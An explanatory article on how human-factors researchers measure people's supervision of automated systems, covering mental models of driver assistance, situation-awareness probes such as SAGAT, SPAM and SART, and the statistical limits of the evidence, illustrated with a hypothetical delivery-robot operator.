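# Measuring how well people supervise autonomous systems: what they know, predict, attend to and do

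## What a human supervisor does and what can be measured

Human supervision of automation means overseeing a machine that carries out a task largely by itself, and stepping in when it goes wrong. Pilots supervise autopilots, drivers supervise cars that steer and brake for themselves, control-room staff supervise power plants, and software developers now supervise AI agents that write code. Each depends on a person noticing trouble and dealing with it in time. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment work together, have been trying for more than forty years to measure how well people do this. It is difficult to measure because most of the time a supervisor has nothing to do, so a careful supervisor and a careless one may both sit in front of the same screen for hours without pressing a button.

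### Supervisory control

Engineers call the arrangement supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) explains the name by analogy with a manager who gives staff general directions. The staff turn these into detailed actions, then summarize the results for the manager. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. In the strict sense, a person sets the starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information, while the computer closes the control loop by sensing its surroundings, acting on them, and using what it senses next to correct the action. Sheridan and Hennessy also allowed a looser sense, in which the computer only processes data for display or expands a command into detailed actions, without any feedback of its own. A supervisor, who sees and acts only through the computer, may not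 be able to tell the two apart.

Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer most closely associated with supervisory control, divided the supervisor's work into five functions. Planning is deciding what the machine should do and when it should stop. Teaching (called "instructing" in the 1984 text) is turning that plan into instructions the computer can carry out. Monitoring is watching whether the automatic operation is satisfactory and making small adjustments. Intervening is interrupting automatic control to stop a task, start another or handle an emergency by hand. Learning is drawing lessons from the experience for future planning.

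A supervisor performs these functions on different timescales, monitoring and adjusting at very short intervals and returning from intervening to teaching at longer ones. It may take much longer for a lesson learned to change a plan. Other sources divide the work differently. In *Automation*, a short note on the state of the field, Sheridan listed six functions, with "programming" in place of teaching and a separate step for diagnosing problems. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers working with AI coding agents and identified seven stages, one of which is waiting. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight of AI by just two activities, monitoring and intervening. Most measures in this field also concern these two activities and the beliefs and expectations that inform them.

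### Noticing a fault and answering a call

How hard a machine is to supervise depends a great deal on whether it can detect its own problems and alert the supervisor. In cars, for example, this ability separates level 2 from level 3 of the six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5, in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

At level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch both the road and the car the whole time and correct the car's mistakes. SAE International (2021) tells drivers in a public chart that "you must constantly supervise". At level 3 the car does all the driving under limited conditions, such as in a motorway traffic jam. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association, the person then doesn't have to monitor the road or the automated driving feature,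 but must always be available to resume driving. When the car reaches the limit of what it can handle, it issues a take-over request (SAE calls this a "request to intervene") and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person gets ready.

SAE International uses the term receptivity for what people must maintain at level 3. It differs from monitoring, since a person can hear a fire alarm without having been monitoring it. Receptivity also covers some failures that occur without a request from the system. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, the person should feel it and act, but they aren't expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror.

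SAE uses "supervise" only for levels 1 and 2, where it means watching the system and responding to its mistakes. A person using a level 3 system is therefore not supervising in SAE's sense, but is in Sheridan's wider sense, because they decide when to use the system and take over when necessary.

The two levels pose different problems for a researcher. When the system issues a take-over request, the time of the request is recorded, so the researcher can measure how quickly and how well the person takes control. At level 2 there is no such request, and the researcher first has to decide when the problem became visible to someone who was looking. Gaube and colleagues draw a similar distinction for AI systems in general, between handover, where a person takes over as the system fails or reaches its limits, and error detection, where the person has to recognise inadequate behaviour and decide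 whether to override it. Many real systems mix the two, with an alarm that catches some faults and misses others. This may be the worst case for the supervisor, who can come to take the absence of an alarm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

A system's level also describes only what the person is supposed to do. SAE International states explicitly that its levels describe expected roles, so a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. Researchers have to measure whether people actually fill the role.

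### Four parts of supervision

In this invented example, an operator at a desk watches six delivery robots, which drive themselves along pavements and cross roads without needing the operator's approval. The operator sees video from each robot and a map of their positions. Robot 4 is approaching a road where a parked van hides one lane, and a car is coming down that lane. The robot's software treats a lane as clear if the cameras detect no vehicle there. The van blocks the cameras' view of the car, so no alarm sounds.

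The van appears on the operator's screen nine seconds before robot 4 would roll into the lane, and the robot needs one second to stop after she presses the button. She therefore has a time budget of eight seconds, which is the time between the first sign of a problem and the last moment when intervening can prevent harm.

One can ask four things about how well she is supervising.

**Representation** is what she believes about how the system works and what state it is in now. Her lasting understanding of how the robots work is her mental model, which should include the fact that they cannot detect what a parked vehicle hides. She should also know their current state, for example that robot 4 is driving itself towards a kerb. She could have one kind of knowledge without the other, as when a new operator follows the map perfectly but does not know what the cameras miss.

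**Prediction** is what she expects the system to do next and when she expects it to fail. If she predicts well, she expects robot 4 to set off into the hidden lane before it moves, and she expects robot 5, which is at a crossing with an open view, to cross without trouble. An operator who expects every robot to fail at every crossing will also be right about robot 4, but she can't use her expectations to decide which robots need her help.

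**Attention** is how she divides her looking and thinking among the sources of information and her other tasks. If she attends well, she checks robot 4's video as the robot nears the road and leaves robot 2, which is waiting on a doorstep for a customer, for later. If she stared at robot 4 all morning, she would catch this fault but miss the next one elsewhere.

**Intervention** means stopping, correcting or taking over from the system. Here she should stop robot 4 within the eight seconds, while it is still on the pavement. A late stop could be worse than none, since it might leave the robot standing in the lane. Good intervention also includes leaving the other five robots alone.

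These four parts are an organising scheme drawn from several research traditions. Most of what we know about representation comes from work on mental models. Research on trust and on how people forecast a machine's errors bears on prediction. Eye-movement studies, many of them with pilots, are the main source on attention, and work on intervention draws on experiments with alarms, vigilance and take-over requests. Each tradition has its own methods, and the four parts may not fit together neatly or cover everything. Fatigue and workload, for example, affect all four but have no place of their own in the scheme. *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications* (Pina, Donmez and Cummings, 2008) instead divides the subject into mission effectiveness, the machine's behaviour, the person's behaviour, the states of mind and body that precede that behaviour, and collaboration.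 That division suits an engineer evaluating a whole team of people and machines, while the four parts suit the narrower question of what went right or wrong in the supervisor.

### How the scheme compares with situation awareness

The most familiar description of what an operator knows is situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided into three levels. *Situation Awareness*, a National Academies Press chapter on displays for infantry soldiers, describes level 1 as perceiving the elements of the surroundings, level 2 as comprehending what they mean, and level 3 as projecting what they will do in the near future. Our operator reaches level 1 when she sees the van, level 2 when she understands that it blocks the robot's view, and level 3 when she foresees the robot and the car meeting in the lane.

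These levels don't quite match attention, representation and prediction. Attention is something a person does, and it doesn't always lead to perception. The operator may look straight at the van and not take it in. In Endsley's account, attention helps to determine situation awareness but isn't one of its levels, so an eye tracker gives only indirect evidence of situation awareness.

Level 2 likewise covers only part of representation. It concerns the present situation, whereas the operator's mental model of the robots lasts from one shift to the next. Endsley treats such models as a resource that people use to reach situation awareness. Projection overlaps more closely with prediction, but it covers everything in the scene, including the car, while prediction as defined above is about the automated system. Prediction can also be more general. An operator may know that the robots fail at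 crossings with parked vans even when no van is in sight. Intervention has no counterpart among the three levels. Endsley's model puts decision and action after situation awareness, and a person can understand the situation fully and still press the wrong button.

### Why outcomes alone are a poor measure

Gaube and colleagues define the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. That seems right as a statement of purpose, but failures are rare, which makes it hard to tell good supervisors from bad ones by counting collisions, even though counting them would be much simpler than measuring what supervisors know, predict, attend to and do.

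A hypothetical example shows how hard it is to compare operators by their records. Suppose the robots misjudge one crossing in 10,000, and each operator's fleet makes 50,000 crossings a year, so each operator faces about five failures a year. One operator catches nine failures in ten and the other catches six in ten. If each faces five failures and every failure is recorded, there is still about a 21% chance that the weaker operator will catch at least as many as the stronger one. If the employer counts only collisions, and one missed failure in ten leads to a collision with a car, the weaker operator has about an 82% chance of a clean record for the year and the stronger one about 95%, so in most years their records will be identical.

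Because real failures are rare, experimenters use staged failures, errors they introduce on purpose to see whether the supervisor catches them. This gives them many more cases to measure, but it makes the test less realistic, since an operator who meets a fault every ten minutes has a different job from one who meets five a year.

Luck also affects the outcome of individual cases. An operator who was reading her messages may still avoid a collision because the driver of the car brakes, or because a pedestrian steps in front of robot 4 and holds it at the kerb. A car may also come round the corner so fast that nobody could have stopped the robot in time. Outcomes depend on the quality of the machine as well. If the manufacturer halves the rate of misjudged crossings, collisions will fall by about half even though the operator does exactly what she did before.

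The same failure can also have different causes. Suppose robot 4 does roll out and the car hits it. The operator may not have known what the cameras miss, or she may have known but expected the robot to wait. She may have been watching robot 2, or she may have seen the collision coming and stopped robot 3 by mistake. Each cause needs a different remedy. Training would fix the first, and fewer robots per operator might fix the third, but neither would help if she stopped the wrong robot because the buttons were badly laid out.

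Outcomes can also fail to show a difference between two designs. The chapter from National Academies Press warns that soldiers in a simulation may work harder to make up for a poor display and so get the same final score as they would with a better one. It also warns that a new device may improve awareness of one thing while reducing awareness of another that nobody is measuring.

Researchers know all this and still rely on outcomes. Pina and colleagues call mission effectiveness the most popular measure for teams of people and machines. When they reviewed their own laboratory's large experiments, they found that they had regularly recorded it, along with reaction times and the accuracy of decisions, but had neglected attention. They attribute this to a habit of choosing measures that are popular and easy to collect. They would still keep outcome measures, noting that a measure of workload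 may reveal little without a measure of mission effectiveness. That seems the right balance, because an operator can have a textbook pattern of eye movements and still let robots into traffic.

### Validity, reliability and intrusiveness

Once researchers go beyond outcomes they need some way of judging the measures themselves, and three properties matter most.

Validity, or more exactly construct validity, is whether a measure captures the thing it is named after. Pina and colleagues give the example of galvanic skin response, a change in how well the skin conducts electricity, which researchers use as a sign of mental workload and which might really be a sign of stress. Asking our operator to rate her own awareness from one to seven has a similar weakness. She cannot report on a van she hasn't noticed, so her rating may tell us mainly how confident she feels. (Confidence is worth measuring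 too, since it affects what she does, but it is a different thing.)

A measure is reliable if it gives the same result again when nothing relevant has changed. A reliable measure isn't necessarily valid. An operator who rates herself six out of seven on every shift produces a consistent score, even if her performance varies. There is often little evidence that a measure is reliable. In one well-known method, researchers stop a simulation and ask people what was happening. The *Situation Awareness* chapter cites a study that found high reliability for this method across two sets of trials, but only four people took part.

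Intrusiveness is the degree to which taking a measurement changes the behaviour being measured. For example, an operator who is asked what robot 4 is about to do will look at robot 4. Researchers have asked such questions while the task runs (live probes) and while the simulation is paused and the displays are hidden (freeze probes), and both methods have drawbacks. Even a measure that requires no questions can intrude, because participants who work out what a study is about may shift their attention towards it. They may watch crossings more, for instance, if they guess that the experimenter is interested in them.

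It is hard to do well on all three at once. An eye tracker interferes little with the task, but it cannot show how the operator interpreted what she saw. Asking her directly reveals more about her understanding but is more likely to change it. Her mental model is probably the hardest thing to measure, and it may not show in her behaviour until it turns out to be wrong. Sheridan, writing when automation in cars was only just arriving, called inferring people's mental models a "very primitive" art and added that some might say it can't be done.

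## Measuring what supervisors know about the system

Researchers trying to measure mental models have often studied drivers, particularly what they understand about adaptive cruise control. This system holds the speed the driver sets and slows down when needed to keep a gap behind the vehicle in front. It is a good test case because it is common and researchers can check drivers' answers against the weak points listed in owners' manuals.

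### General and applied models

Representation is made up of two kinds of knowledge. Seppelt and Victor, two researchers on driving automation, call knowledge of how the system works the general mental model, and knowledge of what it is doing now the applied mental model. Most researchers who just write "mental model" mean the general one. In *From Concept to Action* (Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth, 2024), the general model guides where the driver looks, and what the driver sees then activates the applied model, which amounts to situation awareness and shows in behaviour.

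Researchers can measure a general model at a desk, before or after the task. An applied model changes from one second to the next, so they have to measure it during the task, usually with freeze or live probes. Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth propose measuring both models in the same drivers, but they published their design before running the study, so their paper doesn't show how closely the two models agree.

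Behaviour offers indirect evidence about either model. Metz, Wörle and Neukum (2024) report in *An Online-Survey on User Expectations and Mental Model of Automated Driving* that Seppelt and Victor list monitoring, the use of secondary tasks and response times to hazards among the possible measures. But behaviour can be ambiguous, because a driver who never takes her eyes off the road may know exactly where the system fails or may just distrust it.

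### Ways of drawing out a mental model

The simplest method is a list of true-or-false statements. *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety and Performance* (Gaspar, Carney and colleagues, 2020) used 20 about adaptive cruise control, including the false statement that it reacts to stationary objects such as traffic cones. Such a list is quick to complete and makes it easy to compare people. But someone who guesses will get about half the answers right, and researchers learn only about the beliefs they thought to include. If the operator of the six delivery robots believes that they can hear sirens, the list won't reveal this unless it includes a statement about hearing.

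Rating scales let people express doubt. Beggiato and Krems, whose work later questionnaires drew on, had drivers rate 35 statements about adaptive cruise control from 1 ("totally disagree") to 6 ("totally agree"). But the statements can lead people towards an answer. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) describes a study of 120 people that tested whether explanations of a car's behaviour would correct a mistaken account of it. The researchers asked participants to rate their agreement with the mistaken account rather than the correct one, because the explanations more or less stated the correct one and people might have agreed with what they had just read.

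Another option is to ask separately how confident people are in each answer, though this doubles the number of questions. Confidence ratings help to distinguish ignorance from false belief, which matters because an operator who is sure that the robots can see behind vans has no reason to check. When Metz and colleagues surveyed 211 people about level 3 cars, participants were more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, so the ratings gave some indication of accuracy. But people who were keen on new technology tended to be more confident whether or not they were right.

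In teach-back, the participant explains the system aloud, as if training a new colleague, and the researcher notes what is wrong or missing. This can reveal beliefs that a questionnaire writer would not have thought to ask about. However, it favours people who explain things well, and participants may leave out things that seem too obvious to mention. Gaspar and colleagues used a similar but more limited method. They showed drivers three drawings of road situations and asked how the cruise control might behave, and why. For a drawing of a curved road, drivers got credit for writing that the system might lose track of the car ahead or pick up a car in the next lane. The researchers had decided in advance which ideas would earn credit, so an unexpected belief would count only as a wrong answer.

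Card sorting shows how a person groups things. Our operator might get cards reading "parked van", "heavy rain" and "dog on a lead" and sort them into situations the robots handle and those they don't. Her piles would show where she expects trouble but not why. In a concept map, she also shows her reasons by drawing labelled links between the cards, such as a link from "van" to "camera" labelled "blocks". Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth chose a technique of this kind, the structure-laying technique, for the general model. They note that qualitative methods are better at showing how models develop and differ between people, while quantitative methods allow statistical comparison. Maps are slow to make and hard to score, since two people can express the same idea with different links. Drawing a map may also improve a person's model by leading them to work out a connection for the first time.

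### Scoring the answers

Beggiato and Krems scored each answer by its distance from the correct one. If the correct answer is 1, a driver who answers 2 is off by one point and a driver who answers 5 is off by four. Huang, Yan and He, in *Assessing Drivers' Mental Model of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Using Signal Detection Theory*, turned this kind of distance into a percentage:

score for one statement = (5 − |R − P|) / 5

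Here R is the driver's rating and P is the perfect answer, either 1 or 6. If the perfect answer is 1, a rating of 2 scores 80% and a rating of 5 scores 20%. This method gives partial credit for uncertain answers, which a count of right and wrong answers does not, but it can give the same total to very different drivers. A driver who is certain about everything and wrong half the time scores 50%, and a driver who has no idea and picks 3 or 4 every time also scores 50% on average.

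Distance also does not show whether an operator overestimates or underestimates what the robots can do, and neither does percent correct. Suppose three operators answer yes or no to 20 statements that each say the robots can do something. Ten describe real abilities, such as stopping for a pedestrian in plain view. The other ten describe abilities the robots lack, such as detecting a car behind a parked van.

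| Operator | "Yes" to real abilities (of 10) | "Yes" to missing abilities (of 10) | Percent correct | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 5 | 70% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Ben | 5 | 1 | 70% | 1.28 | +0.64 |
| Carla | 7 | 3 | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |

All three get 14 answers right. Ana credits the robots with five abilities they don't have, so she may fail to stop a robot when she should. Ben underestimates the robots and will probably interrupt them when they are doing fine. Carla's mistakes are evenly split between overestimating and underestimating them.

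Signal detection theory, a method for analysing how people tell a signal from background noise, separates these cases. It starts from two proportions. The hit rate H is the share of real abilities to which the operator says yes, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of missing abilities to which she says yes. The function z converts each proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Then

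d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For Ana, d′ is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28 and c is −½ (1.28 + 0) = −0.64. For Ben, d′ is 0 − (−1.28), also 1.28, and c is +0.64. They are equally good at telling real abilities from imaginary ones, but Ana tends to say the system has an ability and Ben tends to say it doesn't.

The mix of statements matters too. Huang and colleagues surveyed 287 owners of level 2 cars in China using 49 statements, of which 34 were true, so anyone who agreed with all of them would have scored 69%. When the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no, drivers who called themselves familiar with the systems had higher percentages correct. They were also readier to agree, and familiarity did not predict their sensitivity. Some of their apparent knowledge may therefore have been a habit of saying yes. (With the full rating scale, familiarity was related to sensitivity as well, so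 this finding depends on the scoring.)

The bias score in that survey means something slightly different from Ana and Ben's, because some of the true statements described limitations. A driver who readily agrees that the car struggles in roadworks is hardly overestimating it. To read c as overestimation, a researcher has to word every statement as an ability or reverse the scoring for limitations. This caution applies to the finding by Huang, Wang and colleagues, in *Exploring Factors Related to Drivers' Mental Model...*, that drivers' trust was more closely related to their bias than to their sensitivity.

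In *Learning and Development of Mental Models During Interactions with Driving Automation*, Forster, Hergeth and colleagues used another way to deal with the habit of agreeing. Their 52 participants, all BMW employees, used both a level 2 and a level 3 system in a simulator and rated the same six statements for each. The researchers chose statements whose correct answers for the two systems lay at opposite ends of the scale, so a person who agreed with everything would rate both systems the same.

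A total score doesn't show which facts a person is missing. Ana's six mistakes might all be harmless, or one of them might be about the parked van. Results for individual statements are often more useful to trainers. In the survey by Metz and colleagues, nearly everyone knew that a level 3 car asks the driver to take over when the system fails, but only about half or fewer knew that the system does not switch itself on.

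### The Iowa experiments

Two studies by the University of Iowa and the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, provide the most direct evidence on whether people with better mental models supervise better.

Gaspar and colleagues gave 231 volunteers a four-question quiz about adaptive cruise control. People with at most one correct answer were eligible for a "weak" group, and people with at least three were eligible for a "strong" group. The researchers excluded the 91 who got two right. They then widened the gap in knowledge by teaching the weak group only how to work the controls and giving the strong group diagrams and explanations of what the system can't do. Each group had 39 drivers.

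On the full assessment, the strong group averaged 93% and the weak group 66%. The difference was largest on the system's limitations, where they averaged 92% and 47%. Twelve of the 15 questions on limitations were true-or-false, so someone who guessed at those and left the other three blank would average 40%. The weak group therefore knew little about the limitations. Yet 92% of the weak group said their knowledge of the system's functions and limitations had improved during the study, as did 95% of the strong group.

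Both groups then drove for about 40 minutes in a simulator and met several edge cases, which are unusual situations that test the system's limits. The cruise control did not react to three of these: a slow motorcycle, roadworks, and a car ahead that had drifted towards the shoulder. The strong group was more likely to switch the system off for the motorcycle, but the groups were about equally likely to do so in the other two cases. Among drivers who switched it off, those in the weak group came closer to the obstacle (p = 0.04). They also took longer to switch it off, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). There were five collisions in the weak group and three in the strong group, too few to show a difference between the groups. Drivers with higher scores tended to react faster. The correlations between score and reaction time were between −0.31 and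 −0.36, so scores accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in reaction time.

Gaspar and colleagues conclude that the quality of the mental model "clearly impacted" safety and performance, which seems too strong because they did not assign drivers to the groups at random. Eighteen people in the strong group had driven with adaptive cruise control before, compared with three in the weak group, so practice may explain some of the difference. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate what drivers already knew from what they learned in the laboratory.

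In the second study, *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models...* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022), 37 people who had just bought their first car with the system took a shorter version of the assessment six times over six months. Their scores rose from 68.6% to 74.9%, a change that might be chance (p = 0.08). Their confidence rose more clearly, from 70.6% to 84.1%. The two scales aren't directly comparable, because a driver with no confidence in any answer would still score 25% for confidence.

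By the end, 12 of the 37 owners scored fairly poorly, averaging 67%, but had an average confidence of 90%. Their confidence had risen by 18.5 points since the start, while their scores had fallen slightly. These are the drivers to worry about, although the drop in scores is partly a product of the method. The researchers grouped people by their final results, so anyone who happened to do badly on the last test was likely to end up in a weak group.

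Twenty-seven of the owners also drove in the simulator, and their scores did not predict their reaction times in any of the three edge cases. Carney and colleagues attribute this to the small sample, which is reasonable because a study of 27 people would miss a correlation of 0.35 more often than not. The correlation was significant in all three cases when they added the drivers from the first study, but those drivers came from two groups that the researchers had chosen and taught to be different. The pooled result is therefore good evidence that people with a great deal of knowledge and practice react faster than people who know very little, but much weaker evidence that a questionnaire could identify the better supervisors among ordinary owners.

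### Mode confusion and misjudged functions

Many machines have several modes, and a supervisor can lose track of which one is active. *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving* (Novakazi, 2025) describes mode confusion as not knowing which driving mode or level of automation is on. This is a failure to understand what the system is doing, and it can happen even to someone who is looking straight at the display.

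Gaspar and colleagues point out that it isn't clear whether such confusion comes from poor understanding or poor perception. One part of their questionnaire could be used to find out. Drivers see a picture of the dashboard and answer questions such as whether the cruise control is active and whether it has detected a vehicle ahead. A driver who reads the picture correctly at a desk but gets the mode wrong on the road has probably failed to look or to notice. If she misreads the picture as well, looking at the dashboard more often won't help her.

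Some drivers don't know that a mode exists. For *Do I have it?*, a survey from Delft University of Technology, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) questioned 1,487 American owners of recent cars that came with both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance, which helps to steer the car within its lane. The researchers checked the answers against a catalogue of standard equipment and found that 17.1% of owners wrongly said they had no adaptive cruise control and 29.4% wrongly said they had no lane keeping. Yet owners were slightly more confident in their answers about lane keeping. Those who were confident but wrong were less likely than other confident owners to say that they had used the system or that a dealer had explained it.

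Every car in the survey had both systems, so the only possible mistake was to deny having one. An owner who said yes to every feature would have got full marks, and there is no false-alarm rate from which to calculate bias. For the same reason, the rise in accuracy about lane keeping, from about 61% among owners of 2021 models to over 90% among owners of 2025 models, could mean either that owners of newer cars know them better or that they assume a new car has everything.

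Surveys like this count misjudgements but explain little about how they arise. Novakazi, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, combined a survey in four countries, a study of everyday driving, and two road studies in which a test car only simulated automation. All three driving studies included interviews. She argues that drivers' past experience and expectations influence what they perceive of the system. If she is right, two people can watch the same car do the same thing and form different mental models, and marking their answers right or wrong won't show why.

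### From knowing to supervising

A correct answer on a questionnaire shows that someone can recognise a fact when given the subject and time to think. During a shift, our operator gets no such prompt and has eight seconds to see the van, remember what the cameras miss, connect the two and press the button, with five other robots on the screen. Metz and colleagues mention test-track studies by Victor and colleagues in which 28% of drivers hit an object they had been looking at. Some were unsure whether the car would deal with it or assumed that it would. The drivers gave these explanations after the crash, so we can't tell whether they would have answered a questionnaire correctly beforehand.

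Knowledge can also matter well before an emergency, when people decide where to use a system. Gaspar and colleagues cite a study by Dickie and Boyle in which drivers who were unaware or unsure of the limits of adaptive cruise control used it more often on winding roads. Measuring reaction time would not capture this benefit of knowing a system's limits.

A person can also supervise well with an incomplete model of the system. Suppose an operator believes that vans confuse the robots. In fact the van only blocks their view, but her belief would still lead her to stop robot 4 in time, even though a strict answer key would mark it wrong. The same belief wouldn't help her at a crossing where a hedge hides the traffic. A crude model may be enough in familiar cases and fail in new ones, so to find out whether it is good enough, researchers need to test it on situations the person hasn't met.

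Forster and colleagues found some evidence that people can operate a system before they understand it. Participants' ratings of their own learning rose sharply after the first of five practice blocks and then levelled off, and their eye movements while switching modes soon settled. But their mental models were still improving in the fifth block. They began to realise only after the fourth block that the level 3 system would not switch on unless the car was well positioned in its lane. However, participants only switched modes on request, and the study did not test how they would respond if the automation failed.

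Scoring every fact equally makes the problem worse. Of the 37 questions in the first Iowa assessment, 14 were about the controls and display, including one on how many miles per hour the set speed changes when the driver holds the lever. Knowing that counts as much as knowing that the system can fail to detect a motorcycle. It would make sense to give more weight to facts where a driver's ignorance could cause a crash, but someone would still have to decide what score is good enough, which Carney and colleagues call a key unanswered question.

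### Answer keys that go out of date

An answer key describes one version of one system. In the Chinese survey, Huang and colleagues marked each driver's answers against the manual for that driver's own model of car. Carney and colleagues recruited owners of any car with adaptive cruise control and gave them all the same assessment about a typical system, though they acknowledged that real systems differ considerably. An owner whose car detects stopped vehicles reliably could lose a mark for saying so.

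Software updates create the same problem within a single machine. Suppose the manufacturer releases an update that lets the robots share camera images, so that robot 5 can warn robot 4 about a car behind the van. An operator's belief that parked vans hide traffic from the robots is now outdated. If the researcher keeps the old answer key, the operator still earns a mark for that belief, and a colleague who has read about the update loses one. If the researcher changes the key, the operator's score falls even though she has forgotten nothing.

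When a software update changes the correct answers to a questionnaire, results are especially hard to interpret in studies that repeat it over months, because a change in the average score could come from the people or from the machine. Researchers can record the software version with each set of answers, score the answers against that version, and report separately on the statements whose correct answers have changed. They may also need to ask whether operators knew about the update. If nobody told them, their low scores on those statements still accurately reflect what they believe about the robots, but it is up to whoever sends out the updates to fix the problem.

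## Asking supervisors during the task, and measuring without interrupting them

Asking the operator of the six delivery robots is the most direct way to find out what she knows at a given moment. But the question may draw her attention to a robot she would otherwise have failed to stop. Answering also takes time she could have spent watching the robots, and a long interruption may make her lose her place in the task.

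Some researchers question supervisors during the task but try to limit the disturbance. Others infer what supervisors know without questioning them, using physiological signals, behaviour or responses to a staged failure.

### Freezing the task: SAGAT

The best-known freeze probe is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which Mica Endsley introduced in 1988. Researchers interview experienced operators and break the job into goals and decisions to establish what an operator needs to know. They then write questions whose correct answers are in the simulator's records.

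During the test, the simulation freezes without warning, and the video feeds and map go blank. The operator answers a set of questions from memory, and then the simulation resumes. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) recommend three to five practice trials beforehand and no freeze in the first three minutes. Later freezes should come at unpredictable moments, three to six minutes apart. Each should include about 10 to 15 questions and last no more than two minutes.

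For the robots, the questions might look like this:

| Level | Question during the freeze | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which robots are moving? | Speeds in the log at the moment of the freeze |
| Perception | Where is robot 4? Mark it on the blank map. | Logged position, allowing an error of, say, 20 metres |
| Comprehension | Which robots can't see all the traffic on the road ahead? | The simulator's record of vehicles and camera views |
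| Projection | If you do nothing, which robots will enter a road in the next ten seconds? | A copy of the simulation that the researcher runs on for ten seconds |

The words "if you do nothing" matter because, without them, an operator who expects the robot to roll into the road but intends to stop it could truthfully answer that it won't.

The score is the percentage of correct answers. Moens and colleagues advise reporting it separately for each level. Suppose that over six freezes the operator marks robot 4's position correctly five times but identifies the robots with a blocked view only twice. A combined score of 7 out of 12 wouldn't show that she is keeping track of the robots without working out what they can see.

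One objection is that SAGAT tests memory. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, point out that an air traffic controller doesn't have to remember an aircraft's call sign if she knows where on the screen to find it, yet she would answer a freeze probe about it incorrectly. In a later review, Endsley found no support for a relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory. This weakens the objection but doesn't quite remove it, because a person with an excellent memory may still not bother to memorise what is always on display.

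### Asking while the task runs: SPAM

Francis Durso and his colleagues devised the Situation Present Assessment Method, or SPAM, as an alternative that leaves the displays on. The researcher signals that a question is waiting, for example by ringing the operator's phone. When the operator accepts, the researcher asks a question such as "Which will reach a road first, robot 4 or robot 5?" and times the answer. The operator can look at the screen before replying.

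Researchers treat the time an operator takes to accept the question as a sign of workload, since a busy operator will let the phone ring. They use the time from the question to the answer as the measure of awareness, on the theory that someone who understands the situation either knows the answer or knows where to look. They also score accuracy, but most people get most answers right when the information is in front of them.

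Durso and colleagues tested the method on 12 air traffic control instructors, who took almost 10 seconds to pick up the phone and about 4 more to answer the question. Our operator has a time budget of eight seconds at the crossing. If she took as long to accept a question about robot 4, the robot would already be in the road by the time she heard the question.

Letting people choose when to answer also biases the sample. If an operator puts off questions until things calm down, the researcher learns what she knows in calm moments but not in busy ones. Although SPAM measures workload separately, workload can still affect how long she takes to answer, since she may be slow only because robot 2 needs her. Moens and colleagues report that SPAM scores correlate with workload.

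### Rating one's own awareness: SART

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, takes the least effort. After the task or during a pause, the operator rates how much the situation demanded of her, how much attention she had available to supply, and how well she understood what was going on. In the usual scoring,

SART score = understanding − (demand − supply)

If she rates her understanding at 6 out of 7, demand at 5 and supply at 4, her score is 6 − (5 − 4) = 5. If the streets then get busier and demand rises to 7, her awareness score drops to 3 because the job is harder, even though she understands everything just as well as before.

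Moens and colleagues report that most studies comparing SART with probes found no significant correlation between the two, while self-ratings did correlate with workload and confidence. In one experiment, people with higher SART scores were more confident in their answers to questions about the situation but less often correct. People may also rate their awareness by how well the task turned out.

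The controllers in the experiment by Durso and colleagues rated their own awareness at 45 on a scale that ended at 51. In two other scenarios of the same experiment, they noticed only about half of the staged errors. They may have been right about the scenarios they rated, but a scale on which nearly everyone scores close to the top seems unlikely to identify the weaker supervisors.

### How good are the probes?

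Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis reviewed 243 studies of SAGAT and SPAM. She calculated each technique's sensitivity as the percentage of studies in which it detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted, such as between two displays or between experts and novices. SAGAT detected the predicted difference in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that had followed the proper procedure with enough participants. SPAM's sensitivity was 64%. Scores correlated with performance, on average at 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM.

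Endsley created SAGAT, so she was comparing her own method with a rival. Her company, SA Technologies, also lists many publications on measuring situation awareness. However, other people had done most of the studies she reviewed. Salmon, Stanton and colleagues note in *Situation Awareness Measurement* that researchers tend to stick with techniques they know, often ones they developed themselves. Most of the evidence is then about the popular techniques, and a new one may never be properly tested.

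Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) make a more specific criticism in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*. Endsley gave a paper full marks for predicting performance if at least one of its correlations was statistically significant. When she averaged the correlations, she left out those that were not close to significance. The typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, a single test on 24 people is significant about 41% of the time, but at least one of three independent tests is significant about 79% of the time. Most papers would then get full marks even if most of their tests were not significant.

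Bakdash and colleagues went back to 38 of the papers and used all 241 correlations, and the average fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Awareness then accounts for about 8% of the variation in performance, compared with 21% on Endsley's figure. The results varied widely, and a new correlation could plausibly fall anywhere between −0.19 and 0.66. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 papers left out another 139 nonsignificant results or gave no figures for them.

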